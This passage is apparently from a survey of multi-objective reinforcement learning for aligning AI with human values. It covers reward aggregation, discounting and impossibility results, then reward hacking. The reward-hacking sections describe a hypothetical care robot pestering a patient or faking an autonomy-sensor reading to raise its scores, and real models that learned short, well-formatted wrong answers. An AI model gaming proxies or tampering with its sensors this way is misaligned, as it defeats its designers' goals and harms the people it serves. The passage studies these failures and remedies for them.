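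Advocates can reply that the indifference condition is implausible for one person's objectives. Suppose a drug works only if the patient takes it with food. In one coin-flip gamble, the patient gets both on heads and neither on tails. In another, the patient gets only the drug on heads and only the food on tails. Each objective has a 50% chance of success in both gambles, so the condition requires the patient to be indifferent, but the patient should prefer the first because the drug can't work in the second. Hayes and colleagues' point that objectives interact is therefore a good reason to reject the condition here. If the drug and the food were for two different people who each needed only one of them, indifference would be easier to defend, though an egalitarian might still prefer the first gamble because it treats both people the same.

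Harsanyi's theorem also doesn't determine the weights. If a designer multiplies one objective's numbers by ten and divides its weight by ten, the sum stays the same, so the theorem allows either X or Y to rank higher.

Philosophers and economists have had a related dispute about people's utilities. Harsanyi thought his theorem gave utilitarianism a new foundation, but Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) recount that Sen considered it hardly relevant to social ethics. Sen objected that the utilities in the theorem represent choices under risk and may not measure well-being, and the economist John Weymark developed this objection further. Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) grants that the objection had ignored a feature of expected-utility theory, but doubts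 that this feature gives Harsanyi the support he needs.

### Objectives that discount the future differently

Weighted sums have a problem of their own when objectives have different discount factors. In Pitis's example, an agent chooses between work and play at each step. Play earns 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, so its value lies mostly in the present. Work earns 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding the plan's discounted totals for play and work.

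| Plan | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Always play | 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same numbers, so it again prefers to play that day and start work the next. It therefore postpones work forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

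Pitis proves that this is a general problem. The theorem adds dynamic consistency to Harsanyi's conditions, which means that what the agent wants today for tomorrow must match what it will want when tomorrow comes. If objectives may have any discount factors, no combined preference that ignores the past can meet all the conditions. In the proof, when one objective is indifferent between the options, only the other objective matters, so the combined preference must use that other objective's discount factor. Swapping the roles shows that it must also use the first objective's factor, which is possible only if the two factors are equal.

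Letting the weights depend on history fixes this problem. At each step, the agent multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor. After one round of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work a weight of 0.9. Working forever is now worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more and then working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. The agent stores only one extra number per objective. Unlike the running totals that Vamplew and Foale discuss, these numbers don't depend on the rewards received, so the agent can update them after deployment without reward sensors.

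The repaired agent is consistent because it stays bound by the preferences it started with. That is undesirable if it serves several generations, or one person whose values change. Pitis suggests gradually reducing the influence of old preferences, which sacrifices some consistency. In a version of the example where the agent comes to value occasional play, one setting lets it score 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 by its original preferences and still switch to the new pattern after about 50 steps.

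The theorem doesn't affect systems that use the same discount factor for every objective. Pitis observes that researchers who combine objectives have usually assumed a shared discount factor without justifying it. That assumption could be wrong for a care robot, since a patient may discount comfort much more steeply than health.

### Giving up a condition

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) thinks Arrow's assumptions may not hold for AI systems but finds other impossibility results more worrying. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of possible populations has at least one of six unwelcome consequences. One is that, for any population of very happy people, some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Eckersley expects similar conflicts among freedom, knowledge, fairness and other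 goals, and argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions should not have a complete ranking of outcomes.

A system could give up part of the social ordering condition by leaving some pairs unranked, as Pareto dominance already does in MORL. Suppose ethical principles require X to beat Y, Y to beat Z and Z to beat X. If only Z and X were left unranked, X would still beat Z by way of Y, contrary to the principles, so at least two of the three pairs must be left unranked.

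A system could instead assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of the three requirements, so the probabilities of breaking each requirement add up to at least 1, and at least one requirement must be broken with probability 1/3 or more. For a cycle of n requirements, this lower bound is 1/n.

An agent with uncertain objectives still needs a way to choose an action. Eckersley suggests that it take the action most likely to be best if that action leads by a set margin, and otherwise ask a person. This fits Chang's view of hard choices, but someone must set the margin. Eckersley also conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives would be less inclined to disempower others, but offers no proof.

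In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) keep a complete ranking and give up independence of irrelevant alternatives. They consider people with different reward functions who share one agent. Each person scores a policy by the fraction of all possible policies that they like no better, so multiplying someone's rewards by ten doesn't change their scores. They measure these fractions as volumes in a space where each point records how often a policy takes each action in each state. Their version of the Borda count picks the policy with the highest total score, and their max-quantile rule makes the lowest score as high as possible. They prove that some policy always gives everyone a score of at least 1/e, or about 37%.

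Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated agent that inspects five warehouses for five people, each of whom cares about a different one. Maximising the sum of rewards gave a Gini index of 0.44, where 0 means perfect equality, while the Borda count and the max-quantile rule each gave 0.02. The test favoured rules that ignore scale, because it gave people's penalties randomly chosen scales and then measured equality on rescaled returns. It shows that summing arbitrary numbers can be very unfair, but not that summing comparable numbers would be. Some of the voting rules are also hard to compute. Finding the policy that is ideal for the most people is NP-hard even approximately, although integer programming was fast enough for these experiments.

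Conitzer and colleagues' restaurant example shows the drawback of giving up independence here. Suppose an agent books dinner for two people, one of whom always wants the Chinese restaurant and the other the Indian. The max-quantile rule books each restaurant half the time. If someone lists the Chinese restaurant's two floors as separate actions, more of the possible policies involve Chinese food, and the rule books the Chinese restaurant about 71% of the time, though neither person's preferences have changed.

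## Can the objectives be specified well enough to prevent reward hacking?

The designer of a MORL agent has to list the values that matter, find a measure for each, and add any values found to be missing. Mistakes in these tasks can lead to reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the specified rewards but does worse at what the designer actually wanted.

### Simple rewards are still proxies

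Advocates have some reason to expect separate rewards to be easier to design. The care robot's designer could write a reward for compliance and another for autonomy without first working out how the two interact.

A care robot meant to protect a patient's health and autonomy can't observe either value directly. It might count the doses the patient takes and the times it asks the patient's permission, using each count as a proxy for one of the values. The robot could raise the first count by pestering the patient and the second by repeatedly asking permission to open the curtains. Short reward functions make such faults easier to find, but each added reward is another one the robot could game, and neither of these two rewards covers privacy.

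### What happens to values left off the list

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, analyse incomplete lists of objectives mathematically. They describe the world by L attributes, all of which a person wants more of, and assume that limited resources force trade-offs. The person gives a robot a proxy objective that depends on only J < L of the attributes, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy's value.

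"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's reward ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the reward includes, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

Their example is a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designers list only revenue and quality, which are easier to measure. The table adds illustrative starting values and the assumptions that no attribute can fall below zero and that the system raises the two listed attributes equally and lowers the other two equally.

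| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility rises at first, because revenue and quality were scarce, and then falls below its starting point.

Driving an omitted attribute to its minimum isn't always harmful overall. If the designers had also listed diversity, the three listed attributes would end at 5.77 each, for a total of 17.3, which is better than the start. A second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee harm. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must have a low enough minimum. For any level of utility, the robot will eventually push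 utility below that level if the minimum is low enough.

The theorem covers every continuous proxy that increases with each listed attribute, including many non-linear ones, so keeping rewards in a vector doesn't protect a value that isn't in the vector. It doesn't cover threshold rules, but under such a rule the care robot still maximises compliance once autonomy reaches 0.4, so it has an incentive to sacrifice privacy.

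One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine is for the robot to leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy omits. A suitable proxy can then rise only when true utility does. They expect leaving these attributes unchanged to be hard, since the set is large and unknown.

The other remedy is to revise the proxy regularly, each time listing the J attributes that yield the most utility for the resources they use. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the person to respond. Utility then keeps rising until the top J + 1 attributes matter equally, as in the middle row of the table. The person must still be able to recognise which attributes matter most, including those the robot has so far ignored.

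A MORL agent can adopt new weights easily, but adding an objective is harder because it lengthens the reward vector. As of 2024, Deschamps and colleagues knew of no work on reward vectors whose length can change. They mention a naive workaround of using a weighted sum with an algorithm designed for changing rewards.

### Writing values down or learning them

In *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022) ask the designer to define a moral value in two parts. The first is a set of norms that prohibit, permit or require actions. The second is a function that scores actions from −1 (very blameworthy) to 1 (very praiseworthy), which allows for acts such as charity that are good but not obligatory. The resulting ethical reward subtracts 1 for each broken norm and adds the score of any praiseworthy action.

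They tested this on a small game in which an agent on its way to work finds rubbish in its path. The agent can throw it aside, which is quick but may hit someone, or carry it to a bin.

| Policy | Agent's own goal | Ethical reward |
|---|---|---|
| Throw rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 |
| Avoid hitting anyone | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| Use the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 |

Using the bin lowers the agent's reward for its own goal by 0.84 and raises its ethical reward by 0.12, compared with merely avoiding injury. Using the bin therefore ranks first once the weight on ethics exceeds 0.84/0.12, or 7. An ordinary single-reward agent trained with a weight of 7.1 learned to use the bin. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that a large enough weight exists in any finite environment where some policy breaks no norms and earns the highest possible praise.

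The proof covers a single value with no contradictory norms, and it assumes the designer's norms and scores are correct. If the agent could earn praise repeatedly by dropping litter and binning it again, the definition would count this as ethical behaviour. Deschamps and colleagues describe a later version that handles several values, also by computing weights.

Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, learn the measures from people's judgements instead. Each person compares pairs of behaviours and says which better promotes each value and which they prefer overall. The method uses these answers to learn one reward per value for the whole society, group people with similar priorities, and learn weights and a policy for each group.

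The method was tested in two simulated environments. In one, tested with 15 simulated people, firefighters balance professional practice against saving lives at all costs. In the other, tested with 28, a car balances reaching its destination against safety and comfort. The learned rewards matched the simulated people's judgements about each value in at least 95% of the firefighter comparisons, but in only about 75% of those about the car's comfort.

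A reward can predict preferences accurately and still fail to train a good agent. In the firefighter test, an earlier version of the method, which learned from a fixed set of comparisons, predicted 91.5% of overall preferences correctly, yet agents trained on its rewards had a hypervolume of zero. A rival method that kept collecting feedback on the agent's latest behaviour was barely more accurate, at 92.2%, but reached a hypervolume of 35. The new method, which also keeps collecting feedback, reached 39, close to the 40.5 that an agent achieved with the true rewards. These results support Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's case for regular revision.

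The method takes the list of values as given. It also assumes that people nearly agree on what each value means and that they combine values in a weighted sum, which could not express the care robot's threshold. The simulated people satisfied these assumptions by design, so the tests don't show how well the method would work if people really disagreed about what counts as safe.

### Can objectives guard one another?

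Using many objectives might limit the damage from reward hacking even if every measure is imperfect. Smith and colleagues argue that each objective can act as a safety objective, keeping the agent from pursuing the others too far. An agent that tried to make people happy by confining them in a "gilded cage" would score poorly on autonomy, and one that caused suffering while satisfying people's preferences would score poorly on happiness.

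This is a good reason to include autonomy alongside happiness, but adding objectives protects only the values that are listed. Smith and colleagues say their argument holds only if all the fundamental objectives are identified. An objective added as a guard must also carry enough weight to change the agent's choice. If the designer makes every guard very strict, the agent may never act, although Smith and colleagues note that this could be a useful time to ask a person.

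They also worry that when objectives conflict strongly, an agent may gain by modifying or disabling one of them. The care robot's threshold rule illustrates this incentive. With an accurate autonomy sensor, the robot chooses a3 and gets a compliance score of 0.7. If it could make the sensor always read 0.4, it could choose a1 and score 1.0. An agent would reject this plan if it judged it by the patient's real autonomy, but not if it judged it only by future sensor readings.

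A commenter on a post by Smith and colleagues replied that designers can easily manage incentives to tamper by adding reward terms based on physical sensor readings. That may help against some kinds of tampering, but the extra sensors would need protection too. Smith and colleagues regard the problem as unresolved.

### When valid rewards are added together

Reward hacking can occur even when the objectives include the main goal and each measure works as intended. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, format and length (*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*). Each reward ranged from 0 to 1, and the fixed-weight system summed them with equal weights.

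Between steps 35 and 40 of training, the model increasingly gave short, well-formatted, wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, but the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 because the format and length rewards together rose from 1.187 to 1.883, close to their combined maximum of 2.

If an answer earns one point each for correctness, format and length, a wrong answer that meets the format and length requirements scores 2, while a correct answer that fails both scores 1. An answer that meets all three requirements scores 3, so short, well-formatted guesses aren't the best policy even under the summed reward. But once the model mostly makes such guesses, it produces few correct answers to learn from.

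As a remedy, Yuan and colleagues adjust the weights during training, increasing them for rewards that are low, unstable or no longer improving. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the model Qwen3-4B on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.92 | 25.58 | 56.42 | 45.97 |
| Fixed equal weights | 37.53 | 94.36 | 94.18 | 75.35 |
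| Adaptive weights | 60.72 | 70.19 | 69.34 | 66.75 |

Adaptive weighting scored 23 points higher than fixed weights on accuracy but 24 points lower on format. Yuan and colleagues explain that hard problems need longer solutions, which may reach the length limit before the model closes the required tags. Fixed weights have the higher overall average, so adaptive weighting is better only if accuracy matters more than the other two objectives. Most people would agree that it does in mathematics, but that judgment can't be derived from the three scores alone.

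The harm from fixed weights also depended on the setting. With a different training algorithm, fixed weights gave an accuracy of 54.34, close to the untrained model's. On a DeepSeek model, they raised accuracy from 8.49 to 15.87. When the rewards were helpfulness, correctness and coherence, which tend to rise together, fixed weights averaged 78.92 and adaptive weights 79.50. Yuan and colleagues caution that adaptive weighting "does not validate the rewards themselves".

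### Unequal scales and unequal difficulty

A reward can also dominate training because its scores vary more than those of other rewards. The main experiments by Yuan and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the above-average ones more likely. GRPO adds up each answer's rewards, subtracts the group's average total, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals, a measure of their spread.

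Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that GRPO, which adds rewards together before standardising them, favours rewards with higher variance. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their sum has a standard deviation of about 5.1, so the training signal has a correlation of 0.98 with the more variable reward and 0.20 with the other. MO-GRPO standardises each reward before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71.

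An experiment on English-to-Japanese translation compared GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, with MO-GRPO, a variant designed for multiple objectives. Both methods rewarded accuracy and readability. Under GRPO, one model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60, because it learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. Under MO-GRPO, both scores rose slightly. An AI judge preferred the MO-GRPO model's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the GRPO model's.

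MO-GRPO gives each reward similar influence, but one reward may still be much easier to earn than the others. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem using a model that can aim for either correctness or brevity. The table uses one of the paper's settings.

| Aim | Chance of being correct | Chance of being brief | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brevity | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |
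| Correctness | 0.91 | 0.10 | 1.01 |

Brevity earns the higher total reward because the model can be brief every time but can't always be correct. Li and colleagues prove that if a rule treats the rewards for correctness and brevity alike and gives credit for earning only one of them, training ends with the model always aiming for brevity, whatever its starting tendencies. The proof covers a simplified version of GRPO with no randomness in its updates.

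The designer could give correctness more weight, but GRPO can undo this on hard problems. With weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity, aiming for correctness scores 0.83 and aiming for brevity scores 0.19. But if the model gives eight wrong answers to a problem and four of them are brief, dividing by the standard deviation turns the brief answers' scores into +1 and the others' into −1, whether brevity has a weight of 0.1 or 0.5. MO-GRPO has the same problem, because only brevity distinguishes the answers when all of them are wrong.

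Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with one reward for correct answers and another for answers under 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). They measured pass@4, the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | pass@4 | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 |
| Simple addition | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 brevity | 0.213 | 9 |
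| The lower of the two rewards | 0.219 | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 0.217 | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 0.581 | 175 |

An average of nine tokens leaves room for little more than a guess. Taking the lower of the two rewards, a non-linear rule, also failed, so replacing a weighted sum with a non-linear function is not enough by itself. Unequal weights sometimes worked. In a separate test that rewarded negative answers instead of brief ones, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept Qwen3-4B's pass@4 at 0.616, but on a smaller model every weighting tested eventually led to almost entirely negative answers.

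### Giving one reward priority

In the successful version, a wrong answer earned 0, a correct but long answer 0.5, and a correct and brief answer 1. This reward preserved most of the accuracy of training on correctness alone and made answers 44% shorter. Like lexicographic MORL, it puts correctness first, but it is stricter because it gives wrong answers no credit for brevity. An ordinary lexicographic rule would prefer the briefer of two wrong answers, and GRPO could magnify that preference on hard problems.

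Li and colleagues choose the primary reward by training a separate copy of the model on each reward and measuring how far its behaviour drifts from the original. They expect a reward that is easy to exploit to push the model towards answers it would almost never have given before. This procedure selected correctness in every test. They acknowledge that low drift doesn't guarantee that a reward reflects the designer's goal, and their method doesn't handle several primary rewards or cases where no reward deserves priority.

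These language-model systems all combined their rewards into one training signal before updating the model, so the results count most directly against scalarization. A MORL agent that learned a set of policies could keep both the brevity-seeking policy and the correctness-seeking one, since neither dominates the other. A person could then reject the one that guesses. None of these experiments tested such an agent.

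Choosing well from that set would still require a trustworthy measure of the most important objective. Mathematics problems have answer keys and computer programs have tests, but patient autonomy has no equivalent. If the care robot's top priority is measured by how often it asks permission, it will ask often enough before pursuing its other objectives, whether or not the patient has a real say in the treatment.
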